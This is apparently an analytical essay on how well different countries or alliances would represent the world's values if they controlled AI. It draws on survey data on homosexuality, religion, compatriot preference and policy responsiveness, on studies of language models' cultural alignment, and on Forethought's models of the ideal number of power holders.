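| United States and China | 72% | 96% | 98% | 490 million |

On this question, Americans disagree with each other nearly as much as people worldwide do, but the balance of opinion in the United States is almost the reverse of the world's. China's balance of opinion is about the same as the world's, but people there disagree much less. India matches the world well on both measures.

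Adding countries that resemble the United States would not improve the match, however many joined. Adding India would raise it from 57% to 80%. On this question, the United States and China together would match the world better than the alliance would, with or without India, because one is more accepting than humanity as a whole and the other is less accepting. That is partly a coincidence, and it doesn't show whether the two could govern together.

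The assumptions matter most for the alliance without India. If 15% of people in the other liberal democracies reject homosexuality, the alliance's proportions matched figure falls to 49%, and if 40% do, it rises to 65%. With India included, the figure only varies from 77% to 83%. The worldwide share who reject homosexuality is also uncertain, but the United States has the worst match of the three countries whether that share is 60% or 80%.

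#### Religious affiliation

The countries rank differently on religion. Liew and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures for around 2010, in which 52% of people in China had no religious affiliation, compared with under 0.1% in India, 57% in Japan, 46% in South Korea, 27% in Sweden, 25% in Germany and 24% in Australia. Pew's figure for the United States was about 16%. China had 63% of the world's unaffiliated people, which implies that the world figure was also about 16%.

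Consider a smaller alliance of the United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea, Australia and Sweden, weighted by present populations.

| Population | No religious affiliation | Disagreement kept | Proportions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| China | 52% | 186% | 64% |
| India | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | 84% |
| Alliance without India | 28% | 150% | 88% |
| Alliance with India | 8% | 58% | 92% |

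The United States matches the world most closely on whether people have a religion, though it was the worst match on homosexuality. Indians disagree very little about whether to have a religion, although up to 1.5 million of them may have none. If India joined the alliance, disagreement within the alliance on this question would fall by more than half, but the alliance would match the world slightly better.

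The result would be quite different for religious affiliation. Most of the world's Hindus live in India, so an alliance without India would include few of them. But affiliation is a crude measure of belief, especially in China, where many people take part in rituals without considering themselves members of a religion.

#### Patience and Schwartz's values

Comparable figures for China and India are harder to find on other subjects, but smaller groups can serve as examples. Americans, Canadians and Australians average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in patience. If patience follows a bell curve, about 78% of them are more patient than the median human. The three countries have 68% as much disagreement as the world on whether someone is above or below that median, and match 72% of the world's proportions.

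For Schwartz's values, the comparison is with Europe rather than the world. About 25% of Europeans belong to one of two groups: those who prefer novelty and care for others, and those who put care for others furthest above success. The figure is 41% in Western Europe, 45% in the Nordic countries and 12% in the formerly communist countries. Western Europe has 129% as much disagreement as Europe as a whole on whether a person belongs to one of these groups, and the formerly communist countries have 56% as much. Yet the formerly communist countries match Europe's proportions slightly better, at 87% against Western Europe's 84%.

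A minority can be very large in all these cases. In the United States, Canada and Australia, about 90 million people are less patient than the median human. They would lose a vote against the more patient people in these countries by more than three to one.

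## Loyalty to one's own country

People can agree that their own nation should come first and still want opposite things, like the American and Moroccan patriots who are equally loyal to different countries. The between-country shares in the earlier sections don't capture this division. It matters for AI because a state's people could have nearly the full range of views on religion or sex and still mostly favour the same country.

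Suppose that in each of two equally populous countries, 70% of people say their own country should come first and 30% say no country should. Two random people then give different answers 42% of the time, whether or not they are from the same country, so the between-country share is zero. If we instead record which country each person puts first, people from the same country still disagree 42% of the time. But people from different countries now agree only if both say no country should come first, so they disagree 91% of the time. This change in recording alone raises the between-country share from zero to 37%.

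### Dividing money between compatriots and foreigners

Compatriot preference means giving more weight to people of one's own country than to foreigners. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured it with questions that 63,788 people answered in the 2020 Gallup World Poll. They used representative samples from 60 countries, which together have 85% of the world's population.

Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to give it all away to two equally well-off people. They first divided it between a stranger from their own country and somebody closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or a person of the same religion. The stranger's share is called domestic universalism. Respondents then divided the money between a random person from their own country and a random person from anywhere in the world. The second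 person's share is called foreign universalism.

Across countries, average foreign universalism was 37.5%, equivalent to giving $625 to the compatriot and $375 to the foreigner. Average domestic universalism was almost the same, at 38.1%. The two are only weakly correlated among individuals (0.32), so someone who treats neighbours and strangers alike may still favour compatriots over foreigners.

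Most people seem to regard this favouritism as right. Half the respondents had to say what split would be morally right, and across all the questions they gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than the other half did. Telling some of them that the two recipients were equally good people made no clear difference. The philosopher John Rawls similarly argued that cooperation under fair institutions creates obligations to compatriots that people do not have to foreigners. So it is risky to assume that people would stop favouring compatriots if they thought harder about ethics.

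Country accounts for 8.4% of the variation in a score that averages domestic and foreign universalism. It probably accounts for a similar share of the variation in foreign universalism alone, because country, age and a few other variables together explain about 9%. By this measure, most of the variation in compatriot preference seems to be within countries, as with the other economic preferences.

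Country explains more of the variation when the answers are sorted by the recipient's nationality. National averages of foreign universalism typically differ from the overall average by 5.3 points. If country explains 8% of the variation, individuals typically differ from their own country's average by about 18 points. Suppose Poles and Peruvians both match the overall average and each divide money between a Pole and a Peruvian. Poles would give the Pole 62.5% on average and Peruvians would give the Pole 37.5%, so both averages are 12.5 points from an even split. The between-country share is then 12.5² / (12.5² + 18²), or about 33%, slightly more than for questions about sexuality. This figure is rough because the survey named no particular foreign country, and people may treat a friendly neighbour differently from a rival.

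The data also needed heavy cleaning. In 11% of decisions, respondents gave less to the closer person. In these decisions, people who gave strangers more were less likely to say they had recently helped one, the opposite of the pattern in the rest of the data. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many people had answered the wrong way round, and reversed the answers of 4,328 of them. Most results barely changed, but India's did. *Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives India the highest combined score of all 60 countries before the correction and the third lowest after it. Even if the correction is right on the whole, it is hard to say how strongly Indians favour people close to them, and they would make up most of any democratic alliance that included India.

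### Whether democracy makes people more generous to foreigners

If living in a democracy weakened compatriot preference, a democratic alliance might treat outsiders better than other powers would. More democratic countries score higher on the combined measure, with a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for income. To get better evidence on whether democracy is the cause, Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups. In some countries the young have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than the old have, and in others a smaller share. If democracy increases universalism, the young should be more universalist relative to the old in the first group of countries than in the second.

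Someone who had lived only under full democracy would give a foreigner just 2 to 3 percentage points more than someone of the same age who had lived only under full autocracy, and the lower estimate could be due to chance. Among migrants living in the same country, those from more democratic countries had higher domestic universalism but did not treat foreigners significantly differently. Without the reversed answers, the comparison of age groups gives no significant result at all. Democracy may make people fairer to strangers at home, but this is weak evidence that an alliance of democracies would look after everyone else.

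### Pride, closeness to the world and willingness to fight

In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, 67% of Uruguayan respondents said they were very proud of their nationality in 2022, compared with 26% of Czechs in the same year and 35% of Ukrainians in 2020, according to unweighted counts published by IHSN. People are also proud of different things. Pew Research Center's *What Makes People Proud of Their Country?* (2026) reports answers that more than 30,000 people in 25 countries gave in their own words, including diversity in Indonesia and food in France.

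How close people feel to the world varies at least as much. According to IHSN, 70% of respondents in Kyrgyzstan felt close or very close to the world, against 55% in Puerto Rico and 29% in Taiwan. Attachment to one's country is usually stronger. Across the 24 countries in Pew Research Center's *Attitudes on an Interconnected World* (2023), a median of 83% felt close to people in their country and 50% to people all over the world. Many people feel close to both, so these answers don't show whose interests they would put first. When UNICEF and Gallup asked people in 55 countries to choose what they identified with most, 39% of young people chose their country and 27% chose the world.

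The World Values Survey also asks people whether they would fight for their country if there were another war. If everyone in two hostile countries said yes, the data would show complete agreement, even though these people would fight on opposite sides of a war between their countries.

*More than six out of 10 South Koreans willing to fight* (Kang, 2022) reports that 67.4% of South Koreans in wave 7 were willing to fight for their country, ranking them 40th of 79 countries. *Why Should I Defend my Country?* (Lane, Kosnáč and Shults, 2026) reports figures of 34.4% in the Czech Republic and 32.2% in Slovakia. In the early 1990s, about two-thirds of people in both countries had been willing.

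These answers are a poor measure of compatriot preference. Lane and colleagues review earlier research that links them to conscription, perceived threat and memories of defeat in the Second World War. They also change with events. Willingness to fight fell in most countries over the first six waves but rose in many in the seventh, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. *A world more afraid* (Aris, 2026) reports that a different survey, of 94,146 people in 98 countries in spring 2026, found willingness to fight falling.

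A person's willingness to fight for their country seems to depend on the attitudes of others there as well as their own. *Contextual Effects of National Identity on Willingness to Fight* (2026) analysed waves 5 and 6 and found that national identity predicted willingness to fight more strongly across societies than across individuals. Two people who identify equally with their nation may therefore differ in their willingness if one lives among stronger patriots. If so, a state's loyalty to its own could be stronger than its citizens' individual answers suggest.

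### The national glory example

Loyalty to a nation could also change which bargains power holders make. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who each have one unit of resources to spend. Each person values a unit at 1 if it goes to copies of themselves, 0.8 if it goes to their own nation's glory, and 0.11 if it goes to hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. They value hedonium equally no matter whose resources go to it.

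Acting alone, each person gets 1 by spending on copies of themselves. If all ten fund hedonium instead, each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, so they all prefer that deal. The deal has to be binding, because anyone who dropped out while the others kept funding hedonium would do better still.

The essay then adds a second person from each nation and concludes that each pair would rather fund its own nation's glory. This would give each member of the pair 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. But if all twenty people fund hedonium, each gets 20 × 0.11 = 2.2, so the printed numbers don't support the conclusion. It would hold for ten people, two from each of five nations, because hedonium would then give each person 1.1 and national glory 1.6.

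What matters is how large a part of the group each nation makes up. If a group of N people includes k from one nation, those k prefer national glory to the shared good when:

0.8 × k > 0.11 × N

That is true when the nation makes up more than about 14% of the group. Each nation makes up 10% of a group of ten equal nations and 20% of a group of five, however many people it sends.

In a group drawn from a single state, everybody would prefer national glory to hedonium, the shared good. An alliance of the United States and the liberal democracies would be about 37% American. If influence were proportional to population, Americans would choose American glory, while citizens of a small member such as Norway would gain more from the shared good. But the share of influence above which a country's citizens prefer national glory depends entirely on the invented values. If people valued the shared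 good at 0.4 rather than 0.11, that threshold would be 50%, and Americans would prefer the shared good too.

Forethought leaves open whether a deal among compatriots is worse than a wider one, since the people who make it get more of what they want. But the example assumes that one nation's glory takes nothing away from the others. If glory partly means outranking other nations, their efforts to gain it cancel out, and they would have more to gain from a deal to limit those efforts.

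### Why it might matter less

How strongly people favor their compatriots matters, as well as whether they do, and many favor them only mildly. Suppose a state with 4% of the world's people controlled all the resources that AI produced, and gave each foreigner $375 for every $625 it gave each citizen. That state would be extraordinarily generous, since its citizens would receive only about 6.5% of the total and foreigners would receive the rest.

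People expect their governments to favor citizens, however. Cappelen and colleagues also asked whether the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere. Even among respondents who divided money about equally, the average answer lay between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". Many may think that looking after citizens is a government's job. But if a state controlled AI, its government would make the decisions, so this question is probably a better guide than how people divide $1,000 between two strangers.

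Abundance might help even if people favored compatriots as strongly as before. Economists often assume that an extra dollar does a tenth as much good for someone ten times as rich. Under that assumption, the $625 and $375 split means the giver counts a foreigner as 0.6 of a compatriot. If compatriots were ten times as rich as foreigners, the giver would value an extra dollar six times as much if it went to a foreigner. This reasoning applies to goods people can eventually have enough of, such as food, housing and medicine, but not to national rank, which stays scarce however rich everyone becomes.

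Evidence is mixed on whether wealth weakens the preference for one's own country. Across countries, foreign universalism is essentially uncorrelated with income (−0.01). But in the comparison of age groups, people whose country had been twice as rich over their lifetime gave foreigners up to 1.8 percentage points more. Neither result is much of a guide to what would happen if AI made everyone far richer than any country is today.

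Citizens of the same country also differ in how much they favour compatriots. About 27% of respondents split the money equally on average across their decisions, while 6% always gave everything to the closer person. In Britain, Kustov (2020) classed about 30% of respondents as altruists who favour their own country, 9% as altruists towards everyone and 57% as egoists. So any large state would have many people willing to argue for foreigners' interests.

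Within any one country, few people favour a foreign country, so they would not balance those who favour their own. A body with members from every country would include loyalties to many different countries, which would partly cancel. Suppose every country had influence in proportion to its population, and everyone gave each compatriot $625 for every $375 they gave each foreigner. People in a country as large as India would then get about a tenth more per head than people in a very small country. If one state controlled everything and its citizens gave in the same ratio, they would get two-thirds more per head than foreigners.

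Choosing an unusually impartial state would probably not solve the problem. Western Europeans are relatively generous to foreigners in the data of Cappelen and colleagues, but people in a country one standard deviation above the average still give foreigners only about 43%. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people cooperated more with compatriots to a similar degree in every nation, whether their decisions were public or private.

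*Measuring National Parochialism and Explaining Its Individual Variations Using Survey Data* (2024) found that the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened this preference. Cappelen and colleagues interviewed people during the pandemic, between September 2020 and February 2021, so people may be somewhat more generous to foreigners outside a pandemic than the 37.5% suggests.

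## Whose values would reach the government's decisions and its AI systems

A government can act on a single view even if its people hold nearly the full range of human values. In the earlier example, 60% of people in one country and 40% in the other say yes to a question, so the between-country share is 4%. But under majority rule, the first country adopts the policy and the second rejects it. If we recorded the policy each person lives under instead of their opinion, the between-country share would be 100%.

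### Votes, bargains and shares

Majority rule gives the 40% in the first country no influence over that question. If the country instead divided the relevant resources in proportion to each group's size, the minority would control 40% of them. A bargain could give the minority more or less than that, depending on which issues they care about most and what happens if the talks fail.

Suppose the majority and the minority disagree about what AI tutors should teach about religion and how much of the income from AI to save for later generations. Each side has 100 points to divide between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. The majority puts 80 on the tutors and 20 on saving, and the minority does the reverse. A side that gets 60% of its way on an issue earns 60% of the points it put on that issue.

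| Rule | Majority's points | Minority's points |
|---|---|---|
| A majority vote on each issue | 100 | 0 |
| Each issue split 60/40 | 60 | 40 |
| A bargain in which each side decides the issue it cares about more | 80 | 80 |

Both sides prefer the bargain to splitting each issue, because each gives up what matters less to it. If both cared most about the tutors, their points would add up to 100 however they divided the issues, so no bargain could make both better off than splitting each issue.

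The bargain also depends on what each side would get without it. A majority that can outvote the minority would get 100 points without bargaining, so it has no reason to accept 80. It would have a reason if each side started with its own share of the resources, or if the minority could veto both policies.

Proportional division is the most reliable protection for very small groups. If one person in 10,000 holds some view, its supporters get nothing from a vote, but a proportional share of a trillion dollars would give them $100 million. Many decisions can't be divided, though. For example, a country can't both ban and deploy the same autonomous weapon.

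The next table applies two of these rules to the earlier estimates for homosexuality, which about 70% of the world's people reject. It shows how closely each view's influence would match its share of the world's population. For example, most Americans do not reject homosexuality. If American policy followed only that majority, a view held by about 30% of the world's people would have all the influence, so the match would be about 30%.

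| Population | Influence in proportion to numbers | Policy follows the majority |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 30% |
| China | 87% | 70% |
| India | 95% | 70% |
| Alliance without India | 57% | 30% |
| United States and China | 98% | 70% |

The last row treats Americans and Chinese as one electorate. If their governments instead had equal weight and each insisted on its own majority's view, each view would have half the influence and the match would be 80%.

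An alliance that votes by member state can adopt a policy that most of its people oppose. Suppose it has three equally populous members, in which 55%, 55% and 20% of people support the policy. If each government votes with its country's majority, the policy passes by two votes to one, although only 43% of the alliance's people support it.

### Leaders and the public

Well-off people are overrepresented in parliaments. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) mentions this as a possible reason why policy favours richer citizens. Politicians also tend to be better educated than their voters. Education is associated with more Western values, so a parliament in a traditional country may be less traditional than the population, although its members still need traditional people's votes.

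Persson and Sundell review research on whose views politicians share. Bartels (2009) found that US senators' votes reflect the views of high-income citizens better than those of poorer ones. Lupu and Warner (2022) compared left–right positions around the world and found that the wealthy are better represented than the poor more often than the reverse. Political institutions and citizens' political behaviour made no clear difference to this gap. But a left–right score is a crude measure of values, because a politician who wants high taxes and little immigration can get the same score as one who is moderate on both.

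Politicians' views can also resemble those of richer voters for reasons other than influence. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that differences between Republican and Democratic states in the US follow the views of richer voters more closely than those of poorer voters. A state's politicians could therefore seem to listen to the rich when they are only typical of their state's politics.

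Appointed officials, whom voters cannot remove directly, would probably decide much of the detail of AI policy. If Schwartz is right that culture works largely through institutions, these officials may act on the values of their ministry more than on their own.

### Whose preferences policy follows

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of this question in 2014. As Bashir (2015) describes in a critical review, they used 1,779 survey questions from 1981–2002 about proposed changes to American policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of Americans do. They also checked whether the change happened within four years.

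Gilens and Page found that middle earners' support and high earners' support were each linked to policy when tested separately, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.81. When they put both groups into one model along with organised interest groups, the coefficient fell to 0.03 for middle earners but only to 0.76 for high earners. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

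Average citizens could still get much of what they want. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens, 2015) explains that they often want the same policies as the rich, so they benefit without having caused the result.

That overlap also makes the finding fragile. Across the proposals, the two groups' measured support has a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for shared survey error. It is hard to estimate the separate influence of two groups whose support nearly always rises and falls together. Bashir tested this with simulated data in which he set each group's true influence. When he gave middle earners a coefficient of 0.4, about half that of high earners, the method still estimated their influence as practically zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens (2016) disputed the simulation in a published reply.

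Simpler counts from the same data show a much smaller gap. When at least 80% of middle earners favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of high earners favoured it. Bashir found that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often.

Gelman's post discusses a newer objection from the political scientist Peter Enns. Some of Gilens's analyses used only proposals on which income groups disagreed, and Enns argues that this can hide real influence. In the table's invented example, each proposal's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support, so the groups have equal influence.

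| Support among low earners | Support among high earners | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |

Proposals that 10–20% of low earners support pass exactly as often as those that 70–80% support. An analyst who looked only at low earners, or only at high earners, would conclude that the group has almost no influence. The influence shows up only if we compare the first row with the second, or the third with the fourth. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group of cases disappears when the groups are combined.

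Enns finds that proposals are more likely to pass if the affluent like them more than other people do. Gelman thinks this is close to what most people took from the original research. Enns replies that policymakers could hardly know about such gaps in support, so something else must explain the pattern. Both accept that we can learn little about the truly rich from data on the 90th percentile of income.

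Studies outside the United States point to a modest advantage for richer people. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* cites findings of a bias towards affluent citizens in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The broadest comparison is by Persson and Sundell, who matched surveys of about two million people to some 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. They calculated the percentage of each income group whose view matched the outcome, meaning those who had favoured a proposal that became policy within five years or opposed one that did not.

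| Income group | Average agreement with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Poorest 20% | 53.7% |
| Middle 60% | 55.1% |
| Richest 20% | 57.1% |

The gap between rich and poor is small, about three points, but the rich agreed with the outcome more often in 92% of the years. Income inequality, rules on campaign donations, union membership and voter turnout did not explain the size of the gap.

Average agreement varied more between countries than between income groups. Among poorer people, it was just over 50% in Switzerland and about 58% in Denmark and Portugal. So which democracy controlled AI might matter more than whether that democracy favoured its richer citizens.

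The bias towards the rich probably reduces the diversity of values only slightly, because rich and poor usually favour the same proposals. Income also accounts for only a small part of the variation in Americans' values. A government that listened only to high earners would hear most of the disagreement in the country, provided it listened to all of them and not just to their majority. The very rich and the few people who run AI companies could be different, but these surveys include too few of them to tell.

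These governments don't reliably follow majorities either. In Persson and Sundell's data, the majority of the middle-income group got the outcome it wanted on only 51% of proposals, though such counts depend heavily on question wording and on how researchers treat people with no opinion. One reason is that policy tends to stay the same even when most people want it to change. If a government does nothing about AI, it could be leaving decisions to the companies already building it.

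All this evidence comes from proposals that pollsters thought to ask about. Some important choices about AI may be technical or secret and never appear in a survey.

### States without competitive elections

These findings don't apply to authoritarian states. Leaders who face no competitive election can ignore a majority as well as a minority, so the values of a diverse public may have little effect on policy. These leaders still have reasons to avoid unrest, which gives some influence to groups large and angry enough to threaten them, but not to a small group with an unusual moral view.

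A large minority can have less political influence than a smaller one. By the earlier estimates, about 94 million Americans reject homosexuality and about 240 million Chinese people do not, and both groups are minorities in their own countries. The American minority can form organisations, campaign and elect politicians who agree with it, and it may be on the winning side on other issues. The Chinese minority is much larger but can't form an opposition party.

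A democracy's advantage might also not last, as V-Dem's downgrading of the United States suggests. Control of powerful AI could itself make a government less dependent on its citizens, for example if AI systems did work that now requires the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. An estimate of how much value diversity a democracy would bring to AI therefore assumes that the country remains a democracy.

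### How language models answer survey questions

A country's values might also reach AI systems through training, without any decision by its government. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them further to give the kinds of answers the developers want. To see whose values the models reflect, researchers give them survey questions and compare their answers with people's.

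Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did this with ten models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. They used questions from the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered. They put each question to each model 20 times and took its most common answer. They then scored how closely each model's answers matched each person's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

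The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst. The difference averaged 0.09, or about one step on a scale from 0 to 10. Across all the countries combined, the models matched educated, well-off and less religious people better than others. They matched Protestants better than Muslims by 0.05. Some of these gaps may arise because such groups are larger in some countries than in others.

Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how well individuals matched. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including income, education, religion and age. Giving every country the same mix of these characteristics hardly changed the differences between countries, so the better match for Swedes is not simply due to Sweden having more graduates.

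These percentages are higher than most between-country shares in earlier sections, but they measure something else. The match combines about 40 questions, and combining questions cancels much of the variation among individuals. Suppose 40 questions each had a between-country share of 4%, each country leaned the same way on every question, and people's answers were otherwise independent. Country would then explain over 60% of the variation in people's average answers. Real answers are correlated, and countries don't always lean the same way, so the actual figure is lower.

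The choice of questions also affects the result. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 portraits based on Schwartz's values, country explained much less for most of the models. Surveys of people similarly find that countries differ less on broad values than on issues such as the rights of gay couples.

The pattern was similar whichever company had built the model. A DeepSeek model was closest to much the same Europeans as the other models were. However, Wightman and colleagues asked every question in English and had no Chinese respondents to compare the model with. Developers in different countries train on much of the same internet material, which could explain the similarity.

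### Accuracy for different countries

Researchers can also tell a model which population to imitate. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested nine open models on 160 World Values Survey questions. They gave the models descriptions of 2,420 groups from 59 countries, such as young women in Mexico, and compared the probability the models gave each answer with the percentage of real people who chose it.

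The models were generally more accurate for richer and better-governed countries and for those with more internet users. Their errors often made people in other countries seem more like Americans. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, but the Chinese model GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis' own.

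The language of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the country the question names. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. When asked in English about Jordanians, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B put the chance that they would choose freedom at 100%. When asked in Arabic, it put the chance that they would choose security at 79%. So a model can contain information about a population that it doesn't use by default.

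Jian and colleagues also found that telling the models how the same group had answered three related questions made accuracy more even across countries for almost every model. The models were old and mostly small by 2026 standards, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current systems.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 101 questions and 13 combinations of country and language. It compared three ways of mentioning a country: saying that the user comes from there, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap between the model's answers and people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap averaged between 0.31 and 0.37 when the prompt didn't mention a country.

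| Model | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of those questions. Qwen's answers moved slightly away from people's answers when the prompt gave the user's country or asked for predictions about Britain, Canada and the United States.

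All four models adjusted best on religion. They did less well on trust in institutions and views about democracy, the subjects on which a government would most need to know what people think. Models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did not beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers in those languages, so building a model for a population does not guarantee that it will represent that population better.

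### Matching the average and losing the spread

None of these prompts could have closed the gap completely, because each model gave a single answer to questions on which people disagree. If 60% of people say yes, a model that answers yes still has a gap of 0.4.

Training a model to match people one at a time can make this worse. On that question, a model that always says yes agrees with a random person 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time reproduces the population's split exactly, but it agrees with a random person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A score based on individual matches favors the first model, which leaves out the minority's answer as majority rule does.

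In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found this effect in six small models. They trained the models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then asked them to answer as other people from the same countries. Every model's answers moved closer to those of the people it was imitating, but the answers also became much more alike. On the scale used, answers from people of different countries differ by 37.9 on average. The models' answers differed by between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training and by less than 11 afterwards, with one model at 0.5.

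After training, the models chose between 1.1 and 1.7 different options per question, down from between 2.1 and 2.7, compared with 3.6 for people. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models said "not very much" every time. That answer is a safe choice, even though most people didn't choose it, because it is next to other common answers and the scoring gives partial credit for close answers.

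Larger models might preserve more of the variation in people's answers, as might training that rewards a model for matching the percentage of people who give each answer. But a model can score high on cultural alignment while giving nearly the same answers for everyone. Anyone who wants an AI system to represent a population should check both how close its answers are to the population's and how much they vary.

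### What a government could change

The tests covered models as companies released them or as researchers adjusted them, but a government that controlled AI could train its systems differently. Zhang and colleagues substantially changed the answers of six models with data from just 280 people, and a government could choose data that favoured its own views. The current similarity between French, American and Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that they would remain similar if one of those states took control.

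A model's survey answers are also a limited guide to what it does. A model might choose "agree" for a statement about equality and still treat people unequally when it ranks job applicants. If it follows instructions faithfully, its answers hardly matter for the decisions that officials make explicitly. They matter more in the many small cases that no instruction covers, such as how an AI tutor explains divorce to a child.

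In those cases, AI could make it easier to divide influence instead of giving it all to the majority. The same system could give religious and secular families different lessons, close to what each would choose. That would depend on what the government allowed, and the country would still need a single answer on whether to deploy an autonomous weapon.

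## What theory says about the number and variety of power holders

If a few people decided how to use AI and the resources it yields, the outcome would depend heavily on which values they happened to hold. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought uses simple models to estimate that the best number of power holders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Even a small country like Norway has more people than that. In some of the models only the number of people matters, but in others the people also have to differ from each other, so a single country could do well in the first kind of model and badly in the second.

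### Rare people who do great good or great harm

Suppose that one moral view is correct, and that few people would both discover it and act on it. Forethought's model has three kinds of power holder:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched empty space.
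- Easygoers, by far the most common, care about what happens nearby and hardly mind what becomes of distant galaxies.

The resources of space then go to auction. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the rest cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide nearly everything between them. If the two kinds are equally rich on average, the fraction of all possible value that the future achieves is:

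B / (R + B)

B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. If there are no rivals, one bodhisattva is enough to achieve everything, so a second adds nothing.

Now let p be the rate of bodhisattvas in the population and q the rate of rivals. With N randomly chosen power holders, the expected value is:

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. The fraction before it is the share bodhisattvas can expect if the group does. Adding people raises that chance until it is close to 1. After that, adding more only makes the outcome less variable.

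To estimate p, Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely and rivals are about as rare, each tenfold increase in the number of power holders adds roughly the same value, until there are somewhere between 100,000 and 1,000,000 of them. But if more than a tenth of power holders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

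A larger group is also more likely to include a destroyer, someone willing to wreck the future for everyone. A destroyer might want to spread through space as fast as possible, however much that wastes, or threaten a physical catastrophe to extort concessions. In the model, one destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. The last column adds one destroyer per million, a rate within the range Forethought considers.

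| Power holders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

At these rates, the best number of power holders is about 27,000. Forethought considers destroyer rates from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and puts the best number at about 10,000 when it includes destroyers. It gives destroyers less weight than its other considerations because a single person probably could not do so much damage. For instance, the other power holders could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

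All of this assumes that each power holder controls a share of the resources and can use it without anyone else's agreement, but voters have no such share. A destroyer with one vote among 200 million is harmless, but a bodhisattva in the same position can do little good unless the state divides resources among its citizens or lets them bargain. A democracy that decides everything by majority would therefore avoid the danger in this model but lose most of the benefit.

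### Goods that everyone values a little

Rivals could be common rather than rare, with most people wanting vast resources for purposes nobody else cares about. They might still agree on a moral public good, which is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of ten people who could fund hedonium. If N people each have one unit of resources, and value a unit spent on the shared good at m and one spent on their private project at 1, funding the shared good together is better for all of them if:

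N ≥ 1/m

Someone who cares a thousand times more about a private project than about the shared good has m = 1/1,000. Among 500 such people, the deal would give each person 0.5, so they would refuse it, but among a million it would give each person 1,000. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and one, with every order of magnitude equally likely, which would mean that adding power holders stops helping at around a million.

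Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) allows for ratios as extreme as a few billion to one, and gives an example with $100 trillion to spend. A dictator spends $400 on personal needs and the rest on simulated copies of himself. Ten billion people who split the money but can't coordinate spend $4 trillion on their needs and $96 trillion on copies of themselves. If they can coordinate, they spend $1 trillion on their needs and $99 trillion on the shared good, because it receives $10 billion when each person agrees to give a dollar.

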